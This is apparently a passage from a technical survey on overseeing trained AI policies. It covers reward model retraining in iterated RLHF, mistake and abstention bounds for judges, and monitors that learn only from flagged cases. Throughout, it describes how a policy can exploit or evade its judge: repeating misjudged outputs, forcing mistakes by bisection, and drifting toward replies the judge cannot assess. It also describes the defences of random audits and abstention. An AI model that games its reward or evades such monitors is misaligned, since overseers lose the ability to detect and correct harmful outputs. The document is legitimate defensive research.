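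As in the safety case based on debate, a bound on the number of errors is useful only if no single error can do much harm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when a few decisions can't matter much. Scoring replies during training is often low-stakes, because one wrong score barely changes the policy and later updates can reverse the effect. Approving an agent's irreversible actions is not low-stakes.

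The average-case bound from online training is not enough for high-stakes settings, so UK AISI asks whether something like online training could run on an agent's candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. A wrong verdict would then lead only to a correction, provided the true label arrives before the agent acts. If labels come only from observing an action's effects, the judge will still make its mistakes on real actions.

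## Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

The mistake and regret bounds of online learning assume that a judge sees the true label after every prediction. Developers approximate this with iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's replies, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. This lets them correct flaws that the policy has begun to exploit, but the labels are fewer, later and noisier than the theory assumes.

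### One cycle

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four cycles with small models. At the start of each cycle, the current 410-million-parameter policy generated two replies to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human annotators, labeled the better reply in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Each step used 32 replies, and each reply was used four times, so the policy trained on roughly 48,000 different replies between batches of labels.

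This delay weakens any mistake bound. Suppose a judge would make at most $M$ mistakes with immediate labels but updates only after every $B$ outputs. The policy can repeat one misjudged output until the next update. If the labels include at least one mistake from every interval that has any, at most $M$ intervals can contain mistakes, so the judge can make up to $MB$ mistakes. For the monitor with 1,024 possible cutoffs, waiting 48,000 outputs between updates raises the limit from 10 mistakes to 480,000. Nobody knows a useful value of $M$ for a large neural network.

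Labeling only a sample does less harm, because the sample comes from the policy that is exploiting the judge. Among 2,000 replies, a flaw appears about twice if 0.1% of replies have it and about 1,000 times if half do. But if the replies are compared in 1,000 pairs, only pairs in which one reply has the flaw and the other doesn't can show that it is bad. About 500 pairs are mixed in this way when half of all replies have the flaw, but only about two are when 99.9% have it, the same number as when 0.1% do. In the 99.9% case, pairing each of 1,000 policy replies with a reply from the reference policy would produce about 998 mixed pairs if 0.1% of the reference policy's replies have the flaw.

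Annotators also make mistakes. One wrong label can make the halving algorithm discard the perfect candidate, although the weighted-experts method tolerates such errors. If annotators err independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong in 5.8% of cases and a majority vote of 15 in 0.4%. Voting doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. If most of them prefer longer replies regardless of quality, the reward model only learns that preference more precisely from more labels.

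### What new labels guarantee

Retraining improves the guarantee because each reward model only has to be accurate about the next policy. For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy whose replies the annotators labeled, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the policy trained on the resulting reward model, and $e = \hat r - r^*$ the reward model's error. The density ratio $w = \pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ averages 1 under the old policy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

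$$\text{true gain} = \text{predicted gain} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(w-1)\,e] \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})}\;\,\mathrm{sd}_{\text{old}}(e).$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the standard deviation, and comparisons couldn't reveal such a constant. The coverage condition is that $\chi^2$ stays small, which means the old policy must already give reasonable probability to the outputs the new policy favors.

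Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of four rounds makes no reply more than ten times as likely as before. Then $\chi^2$ is at most 9 per round, and the true gain falls short of the predicted gain by at most 0.3 per round, or 1.2 in total. Without retraining, the density ratio to the original policy could reach 10,000 and the shortfall could reach 10. This comparison assumes that every new reward model is as accurate on its own training distribution as the first was. The guarantee also covers only improvement from one round to the next, and a policy that never produces the best replies may never get labels on them.

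### Results over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues measured true reward with the same 7-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels, so their results can't reveal errors that human annotators would share. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive at large distances, as long as each round restarted the policy from its original weights.

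Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round a reward model trained on the pool has 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so the improvement could come from having more data. A variant that used only the latest 1,000 labels did somewhat worse than pooling but also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. This variant had only four random seeds, while the others had eight.

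Gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. The averages also did not show that, in every round, the distributions of learned and true rewards drifted apart again when the policy moved far enough.

Fresh labels did not restore a policy that had already collapsed. When each round continued from the previous policy's weights, average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety after long optimization. Starting each round partway between the previous policy's initial and final weights steadily improved results on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

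The cycle of optimizing and retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. In the terms of performative prediction, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and retraining on that policy's outputs gives back the same reward model. The standard convergence theorem requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.0001. At the exact optimum for that weight, raising one reply's score by even 0.001 multiplies its odds against any other reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

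### Gains without new labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons and weight each pair by

$$w(y_1, y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. A limited reward model can't fit preferences everywhere, and the weights make it more accurate on the kinds of replies that the policy now produces. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units, three rounds of this led to a nearly optimal policy, while standard training stalled.

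The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, $W$. If a reply can become ten times likelier, $W$ is 100. For losses between 0 and 1, it then takes 7.4 million comparisons to bring the sampling-noise part of the bound below 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with 738 without any shift. Reweighting also can't expose a flaw that appears in none of the labeled replies.

Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language experiments to keep them from varying too much, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with their method, averaged over three seeds. But the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that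 change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without retraining the reward model. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method. Retraining more often made results worse, perhaps because the method resets another learned component, the value function, each time.

Fresh samples can also help when the reward model stays frozen. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, with a version that samples 25 new replies to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and trains the policy on the best and worst. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a win rate of 49.7% with ordinary DPO and 56.1% with fresh samples. The new samples contain no new information about human preferences, so the paper's preferred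 explanation is that a reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. An improvement over several rounds of iterated RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the new labels corrected the reward model, unless the experiment includes a control in which a frozen reward model scores fresh samples.

### Underrated replies and the eluder dimension

New labels correct a reward model's overestimates much more readily than its underestimates. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's replies share some style, and training reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty of weight $\tau$. If the reward model overrates the style by $5\tau$, the style's share of the policy's replies rises to 60%, and a sample of 2,000 contains about 1,200 examples. If it underrates the style by the same amount, the share falls to 0.007%, and the sample will probably contain no examples, so the mistake persists from round to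 round.

Retraining can correct such mistakes only if the policy tries outputs whose quality is still uncertain. In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced a measure of how long this can take. They illustrate it with a politician who wants to hide a position from reporters but must tell them something each time that doesn't follow from earlier statements. In this analogy, the eluder dimension is the number of statements the politician can make before the reporters work out the position.

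Formally, an output $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier outputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if two judges $f$ and $g$ in the class satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(a_i)-g(a_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f(a) - g(a) > \varepsilon.$$

The $\varepsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of outputs in which, for some fixed $\varepsilon' \geq \varepsilon$, each output is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the ones before it. If judges answer yes or no and the labels have no errors, labeling an output on which the judges that fit all earlier labels disagree can happen at most that many times.

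Disagreements can far outnumber mistakes. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula by which the class of 1,024 cutoffs has an eluder dimension of 1,023. If only a score of 1,024 is harmful, a policy can send harmless outputs that score 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only one of the remaining cutoffs would flag each output. The majority vote is therefore right almost every time, but each label eliminates only one cutoff.

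For linear judges with $d$ features, the eluder dimension is of order $d\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights. With 4,000 features and $R/\varepsilon = 100$, the dimension is about 18,000, ignoring constants. Preference labels depend on scores through a sigmoid, which multiplies the known upper bound by the squared ratio of the sigmoid's steepest slope to its flattest. If score differences go up to 5, this factor is about 1,400.

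Neural networks can have a far larger eluder dimension. A rectified linear unit, a basic component of many networks, outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of a single such unit is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$, which is 10 billion for $d = 20$ inputs and $R/\varepsilon = 40$. The unit can be zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction. There is room for exponentially many regions that don't overlap, and checking one gives almost no information about the others. The eluder dimension can overstate the difficulty, though. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a different algorithm does better on this class than the eluder dimension suggests.

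### Seeking or avoiding uncertain outputs

An optimistic learner reverses the pessimistic rule by scoring each reply at its highest plausible reward. It counts an estimate of 8, give or take 3, as 11, so it favors replies whose rewards are uncertain.

Russo and Van Roy explain why this works when every choice gets a label. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, the chosen output's highest plausible reward is at least the true reward of the best output. The chosen output's true reward therefore falls short of the best by no more than the gap between its own highest and lowest plausible rewards. If the gap is small, the output is nearly the best available, and if the gap is large, the label is informative. Over $T$ labeled outputs, the total shortfall is of order $\sqrt{d_E \ln N \cdot T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $N$ is the number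 of functions needed to approximate the class.

This guarantee does not require the starting policy to cover good outputs, but it can require a huge number of labels. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the total shortfall over $T$ labels is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. With 4,000 features, reducing the average shortfall to 10% of the reward range takes about 1.6 billion labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Optimism can also fail. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a reward, representable by a two-layer network, that may include a bonus in an unknown direction. The optimistic learner keeps searching for the bonus even when it doesn't exist, and each label rules out only an exponentially small fraction of the directions.

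Optimism is useful for choosing which replies to send to annotators. But the policy trains for thousands of steps between labels, and optimism would reward it for exploiting uncertainty during those steps, so caution makes more sense there. Wolf and colleagues tested a cautious rule that gives each reply the lowest score from any reward model trained so far. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the rule's results by the fourth round were close to those from pooling all the labels. It did worse with smaller reward models.

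### Monitors that learn only from flagged cases

Many monitors get labels only for the actions they flag, because the actions they clear go ahead without being investigated. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called this problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) recounts the original example, in which a learner at a packaging plant judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it.

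Suppose the monitor from the earlier example, with 1,024 possible cutoffs, has a true cutoff of 50, and the policy sends only outputs that score 100, which are all harmful. Of the possible cutoffs, 100 would flag these outputs and 924 would clear them, so the majority vote clears them. Nobody investigates cleared outputs, so no cutoff is eliminated and the monitor makes the same mistake in every round.

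Helmbold, Littlestone and Long repaired this with random checks. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the proof. Take a learner that, with full labels, would miss at most $M_-$ harmful cases and raise at most $M_+$ false alarms. Whenever it would clear a case, flag the case anyway with probability $p$. Each miss that a check catches teaches the learner what a full label would have taught it, so $M_-$ catches are enough, and each takes $1/p$ tries on average. The checks also add at most $pT$ false alarms over $T$ rounds. The expected number of mistakes is at most

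$$M_+ + \frac{M_-}{p} + pT \;=\; M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-} \qquad\text{for } p = \sqrt{M_-/T}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and $M_- = 10$, the monitor checks 3.2% of the cases it would clear. In the example, it misses about 31 harmful outputs on average before a check catches one, and the label from that check eliminates all 924 wrong votes. The argument holds for an adaptive policy as long as it can't predict which cases the monitor will check.

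The table compares limits on the total number of mistakes for this monitor. For random checks, the limit is on the expected number.

| Method | Labels | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All cases | 10 | 10 |
| Majority vote | Flagged cases only | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Majority vote with random checks | Flagged cases only | 642 | 6,335 |
| Flag if any remaining cutoff would | Flagged cases only | 1,023 | 1,023 |

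The method in the last row never misses a harmful output. Each of its false alarms eliminates at least one cutoff, so there can be at most 1,023. Random checks can also put more weight on misses. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best $p$ is ten times higher. Over 10,000 rounds, the monitor then misses at most 22 harmful outputs on average, but raises up to about 3,200 false alarms.

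A monitor that flags on any suspicion would flag nearly everything if any one of unlimited styles could be the only harmful one. Raman and colleagues proved that every monitor then makes on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes over $T$ rounds in the worst case. They also extended the random checks to noisy labels and imperfect candidates. With 1,024 cutoffs and a million rounds, the monitor makes at most about 7,900 more mistakes than the best cutoff, compared with at most 1,862 more when it sees every label.

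A monitor does better if it can choose the order in which it reviews a fixed batch of logged outputs. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that a finite VC dimension is then enough for learning. Suppose outputs are harmful when they score above an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale, a case where a policy that picks the order can force endless mistakes. The monitor can instead start with the highest score, flag each output until the first false alarm, and then clear everything below, so it makes at most one mistake. Choosing the order helps little when only one style among unlimited possibilities is harmful, and the worst-case number of mistakes still grows roughly as the square root of the batch size.

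## Letting the judge abstain

If a monitor must always answer and risk scores are continuous, a policy can make it wrong in every round by repeatedly bisecting the uncertain range. If the monitor may abstain, the same policy may cause only abstentions. However, it is hard to abstain on inputs the policy chose to cause errors without also abstaining on a large share of ordinary cases.

### Abstaining on a fixed distribution

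Selective classification, the oldest form of this idea, dates from Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. A selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to answer. Developers measure its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its error rate on those inputs. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $\alpha$, the best rule abstains whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds $\alpha$.

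Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of outputs from the reference distribution. If it abstains on the 10% where it is least confident, and those contain 90% of its errors, it is wrong on about 0.11% of the outputs it still judges. The remaining errors are ones where the judge is confident, so abstention does nothing to stop a policy that finds them.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that if a selective classifier decides in advance which inputs to accept, an adversary can defeat it by finding one accepted error and repeating it. To do better, the judge has to use labels for the policy's outputs, or at least the outputs themselves.

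### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a much stricter standard. An adversary chooses every input, and the learner must never give a wrong answer, except for a small probability that the whole run fails. The learner may abstain a limited number of times, and it sees the true label only when it abstains.

For a finite class with noise-free labels, a simple algorithm meets this standard. The judge answers only if all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it abstains, and the label then eliminates at least one candidate, so $N$ candidates lead to at most $N-1$ abstentions. For the monitor with 1,024 possible cutoffs, the limit is 1,023 abstentions, and a policy can force all of them by trying the scores in order. Halving makes at most 10 mistakes in the same setting. If exactly one of a million outputs is harmful, the abstaining judge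 may abstain 999,999 times, while a judge that answers "harmless" until someone corrects it makes one mistake.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions needed. Suppose the judge follows the majority whenever fewer than 32 of the 1,024 candidates disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the judge abstains at most 32 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the judge can then avoid further mistakes with at most 30 more abstentions. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the total number of abstentions to about $\sqrt{2N}$, or 45. With $k$ mistakes allowed, $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions are enough.

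| Mistakes allowed | Limit on abstentions with 1,024 cutoffs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Judges that output numerical scores can also meet the strict standard. If the true reward is an exact linear function of $d$ features, the judge can work out the reward of any output whose features are a linear combination of those it has already seen, so it abstains at most $d$ times. Noise makes meeting the standard much harder. The 2008 bound for noisy linear rewards is of order $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, which for 4,000 features and an accuracy of 0.1 is 640 trillion abstentions, ignoring logarithms. Even for a single pair of replies, estimating the share of annotators who prefer the first to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 abstentions.

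The standard also assumes that one candidate is exactly right. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) is an attempt to relax this assumption. When scores are continuous, there is no limit on the number of abstentions.

### Comparing the policy's outputs with the training data

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the judge see a batch of unlabeled outputs before deciding which to accept. In their PQ learning framework, the judge gets labeled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabeled ones from any other distribution $Q$. It must make few errors on $Q$ and reject few inputs from $P$. For a reward model, $P$ would be the reference distribution and $Q$ the distribution of the optimized policy's outputs. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the unlabeled examples are provably necessary.

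The Rejectron algorithm first trains a judge $h$ on the labeled examples. It then searches the class for another judge that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Each round of rejection removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the original batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

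When the search ends, $h$ can be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. If it were wrong on more, the true rule itself would be a suitable rival, because it fits all the training examples. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so by an argument from VC theory it rejects few new examples from $P$. With $n$ labeled examples, a batch of the same size and VC dimension $d$, both shares are at most

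$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d = 10$ and a million examples, this is about 2%.

The bound on errors holds for every batch, including one from an adversary who knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm. A developer could therefore rerun Rejectron on each new batch of policy outputs without collecting new human labels. If the policy keeps repeating a flaw, the flawed outputs make up a large part of the batch. Some rival classifier that fits the training data then disagrees with $h$ about them, and Rejectron rejects them.

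But the 2% is a share of the whole batch, so if the judge accepts only 4% of a batch, half of its answers could be wrong. The rejection rate also depends on how far the policy has moved. A judge that rejects 2% of reference outputs rejects at most 20% of the policy's if the density ratio is at most 10, but it may reject everything once the two distributions no longer overlap. Finally, the method needs an optimizer that finds the best-fitting rival, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

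In an experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues imitated a spammer by finding letters that a trained classifier got wrong and repeating them many times. In a second test they mixed in capital letters, which the training data did not contain. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels reached high accuracy while rejecting mostly the repeated letters and the capitals.

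### Clean inputs mixed with chosen ones

A monitor that has to rule on each action as it arrives can't wait for a full batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies the online version of the problem. Before the first round, an adversary fixes a clean distribution and a labeling rule from the class. In each round, the adversary either lets the judge receive a fresh draw from the clean distribution or injects an input of its choice. The judge answers or abstains and then sees the true label, but it is not told whether the input was clean.

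Every mistake counts against the judge, whether the input is clean or injected, but an abstention counts against it only if the input was clean. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, but their labels must follow the same rule as those of the clean inputs. For a monitor, the clean inputs might be prompts from ordinary users and the injected ones prompts from attackers.

For cutoffs on a continuous scale, it is enough for the judge to answer only when all remaining cutoffs give the same verdict. It then makes no mistakes. A clean score can fall in the uncertain range only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier clean score on its side. Among $n$ clean scores, the latest one does so with probability at most $2/n$. Summing over $T$ rounds bounds the expected number of clean abstentions by roughly $2\ln T$, or about 28 in a million rounds. The bisecting policy can now only make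 the judge abstain, which is not penalized.

The same rule fails for a slightly richer class, in which outputs are harmful if their score lies in some unknown narrow band. Until the judge has seen a harmful output, almost any new score could lie in the band, so the judge would abstain on nearly every clean input. It should instead answer "harmless" for a score between two harmless ones. If that answer is wrong, the judge has located the band, and that information justifies one mistake. An efficient judge should therefore abstain only when a mistake would reveal little.

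### The weighted shattering algorithm

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, turned this principle into an algorithm for any class of finite VC dimension $d$. Suppose first that the judge knows the clean distribution. Let $V$ be the set of remaining candidates, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean draws, meaning that the candidates in $V$ can label those draws in every possible way. The judge measures its remaining uncertainty by

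$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

where $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses and $\rho_0(V) = 1$ as long as any candidate remains.

When an input arrives, the judge computes what $\Theta$ would become under each of the two possible labels. If both values are above three quarters of the current $\Theta$, the judge would learn little from either label, so it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the candidates that made the same mistake.

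The limit on mistakes follows quickly. $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always survives. Each mistake leaves the judge with the smaller of the two values, which is at most three quarters of the current $\Theta$. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

The limit on abstentions holds because if the candidates that give an input $x$ one label and those that give it the other can each shatter the same set of draws, then all the candidates together can shatter that set with $x$ added. The two possible values of $\Theta$ therefore add up to at most $\Theta(V)$ plus a surplus, which measures how often $V$ shatters $x$ together with fresh draws. An abstention requires the two values to add up to more than $1.5\,\Theta(V)$, so the surplus must exceed half of $\Theta(V)$.

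When $x$ is itself a clean draw, $x$ and $k$ fresh draws are just $k+1$ clean draws. The average surplus is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta^k\rho_{k+1}(V) \;\le\; \frac{\Theta(V)}{\beta}.$$

A nonnegative quantity with this average exceeds $\Theta(V)/2$ with probability at most $2/\beta$. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$.

For cutoffs on a continuous scale, $\Theta(V) = 1 + \beta r$, where $r$ is the clean probability of the uncertain range. With $\beta = 10^6$, the judge always answers while $r$ is above $10^{-6}$. The bisecting policy can force 20 mistakes, each of which halves the range. After that, the judge abstains on every midpoint the policy sends, and a clean score falls in the range less than once in a million rounds.

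The table shows the limits for a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds.

| $\beta$ | Most mistakes | Most expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

The original algorithm by Goel and colleagues allows about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions in the same setting. It goes through the values of $k$ one at a time, with a new allowance of mistakes for each.

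These limits hold against an adaptive adversary, but they are less impressive for judges that run on real computers. A linear judge with ten 16-bit weights has at most $2^{160}$ settings, so the halving algorithm makes at most 160 mistakes without abstaining. The abstaining judge's limit is lower only if it is allowed to abstain on more than 2% of clean inputs. Its main advantage is that its limit doesn't depend on numerical precision, which matters for classes that are infinite or very finely divided.

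Computing $\Theta$ typically takes time exponential in the VC dimension. Knowing the clean distribution is also a strong requirement. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) notes that the 2023 algorithm needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating these answers naively would take about $T^{O(d)}$ samples. Sampling from a reference policy is therefore not enough by itself.

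### When the judge doesn't know the clean distribution

A judge without access to the clean distribution could estimate $\rho_k$ from the inputs it has received, but the adversary can corrupt the estimate by injecting many copies of one input. Blanchard and colleagues replace the probabilities with a weighted count of past inputs whose labels the rest of the history doesn't determine. Extra copies add nothing to this count. Older inputs get more weight, so the judge resolves old uncertainties first.

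Against an oblivious adversary, which fixes its injections in advance, the judge can keep its mistakes to order $T^{a}$ and its expected clean abstentions to order $d\,T^{1-a}$, for any $0 \le a < 1$. The best balance makes both of order $\sqrt{dT}$. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the explicit limit on mistakes at this balance is about 21,500, compared with 480 when the judge knows the distribution. Lowering that limit to 480 raises clean abstentions to the order of 145,000. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, had earlier given the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with mistakes and clean abstentions both of order $T^{3/4}$ when balanced.

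Edelman and Goel proved that no judge can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$, even at VC dimension 1. Suppose a million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the inputs are random draws from 1,000 possibilities, one of which is harmful. Finding the harmful input in one block reveals nothing useful about later blocks. The adversary injects every block except one, chosen at random, which is clean. Until a block's harmful input turns up, answering "harmless" is wrong about one time in 1,000, and an abstention has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling in the clean block. Either choice therefore adds about 0.001 expected errors per round, for a total of order 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues extended this result to higher VC dimensions, which shows that their tradeoff has the best possible form. But their proof has a very small constant, and guarantees only about three errors in the example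 with $d = 10$.

A policy in training reacts to the judge, so the adaptive case matters more, and the results there are weaker. The proof for oblivious adversaries reorders the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed. This doesn't work for an adaptive adversary, which would have responded to the new order with different injections. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by running many experts that each guess which past inputs were clean, and weighting them by their performance. Their method works only for classes with additional structure. For linear judges with $p$ features, the tradeoff has the same form in $T$, plus a term of order $p^5\ln^5 T$. With only two features, that term already exceeds a million when $T$ is a million, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is vacuous at this scale. It is still an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable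 against adaptive injections.

### Which labels the judge sees

The motivating example in the 2026 paper by Blanchard and colleagues is a processor that guesses which branch a program will take. Running the program soon shows the right answer with no extra work. Labels for a reward model or monitor usually require human work, so it matters which labels the guarantees use.

When the judge has access to the clean distribution, the algorithm uses only the labels of its mistakes, so hiding the label after an abstention doesn't affect it. When the distribution is unknown, a judge that stored the labels it received would have a history containing only the cases it chose to answer. Blanchard and colleagues instead store every input without its label, use labels only to discard candidates after a mistake, and periodically restore all the candidates. Against oblivious adversaries, this increases the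 number of abstentions by only a constant factor plus a term of order $d\ln^3 T$.

Human review usually reverses this pattern. A monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person gets labels when it abstains, but nobody checks the cases it decides. The strict standard of 2008 fits this arrangement because it allows no wrong answers. The weighted shattering algorithm doesn't fit, because an unnoticed mistake eliminates no candidates, so a policy can trigger the same mistake indefinitely.

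Random audits fix this, as they do for monitors that learn only from flagged cases. If a person checks each answer with probability $p$, the audits can catch at most 480 mistakes in the earlier example, so the expected total is at most $480/p$. Checking 1% of answers limits the expected total to 48,000 mistakes, and the limit on clean abstentions stays the same.

### When every input comes from the policy

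A reward model in a training loop scores only the policy's outputs. If the optimized policy writes every input, no round is clean, so a judge can abstain every time without exceeding the limit on abstentions in clean rounds. The limit on mistakes still holds. Adding outputs from the reference policy would restore some clean rounds, but the judge could still abstain on everything the optimized policy writes.

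A cap on the density ratio makes the guarantee useful again. In any round, the inputs on which the judge would abstain have total probability at most $2/\beta$ under the clean distribution. If no output is more than $W$ times as likely under the policy as under the clean distribution, the policy produces one of these inputs with probability at most $2W/\beta$. Setting $\beta = WT$ keeps expected abstentions on the policy's outputs to at most two over all $T$ rounds. With $W = 1{,}000$, a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, this raises the limit on mistakes from 480 to 720. If the policy exceeds the cap, the limit on mistakes still holds and only the abstentions increase. For a judge that must always answer, the guarantee can fail entirely if the policy exceeds the cap.

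The labels also have to follow one fixed rule from the class. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that when an adversary chooses the test inputs, learning is possible only if something connects the test labels to the training labels. Human preferences don't follow one fixed rule whenever annotators disagree about the same pair of replies. In the weighted shattering algorithm, a single false label after a correct answer can eliminate the true rule, and then neither limit is guaranteed.

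Noise also weakens the batch method. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best candidate is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below order $\sqrt{\eta}$. At a noise rate of 1%, then, no algorithm can guarantee a total below about 10%, ignoring constants. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the injection model to labels that are random given the input.

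### What score an abstention should earn

A training algorithm needs a score for every output, and the score given to abstentions changes what the policy learns. Suppose bad replies score 0, good ones score 1, and abstentions score 0.5. On a hard prompt, 99% of the reference policy's replies are bad and 1% make the judge abstain. At the exact optimum with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, 60% of the policy's replies to that prompt make the judge abstain.

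Leaving abstentions out of the batch has a similar effect. In algorithms that compare each reply's score with the group's average, leaving a reply out is equivalent to giving it an average score. Training makes the replies that the judge recognizes as bad less likely, and part of their probability moves to replies the judge can't assess.

Giving abstentions the lowest score removes this incentive and is a form of pessimism. But it also makes the policy abandon good replies that the judge doesn't recognize. Suppose 1% of replies are recognizably good, 1% are excellent but unfamiliar, and the rest are bad. With the same penalty weight, the share of excellent replies falls from 1% to about 0.005%, so new labels will rarely correct the judge.

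Sending every abstention to a person avoids both problems but may cost too much. A cheaper version checks a random 5% of abstentions, multiplies their scores by 20 and gives the unchecked ones 0. Each reply then gets its true score on average, though training becomes noisier. The method still needs enough checks to find rare good replies. UK AISI lists a more general version as an open problem: whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. It suggests starting with selective versions of existing methods, such as "selective debate".

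### Asking for help before irreversible actions

A limit of 480 mistakes gives little protection if one mistake can be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. The product matters because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% risk per action has an 86% chance of causing a catastrophe within 2,000 actions.

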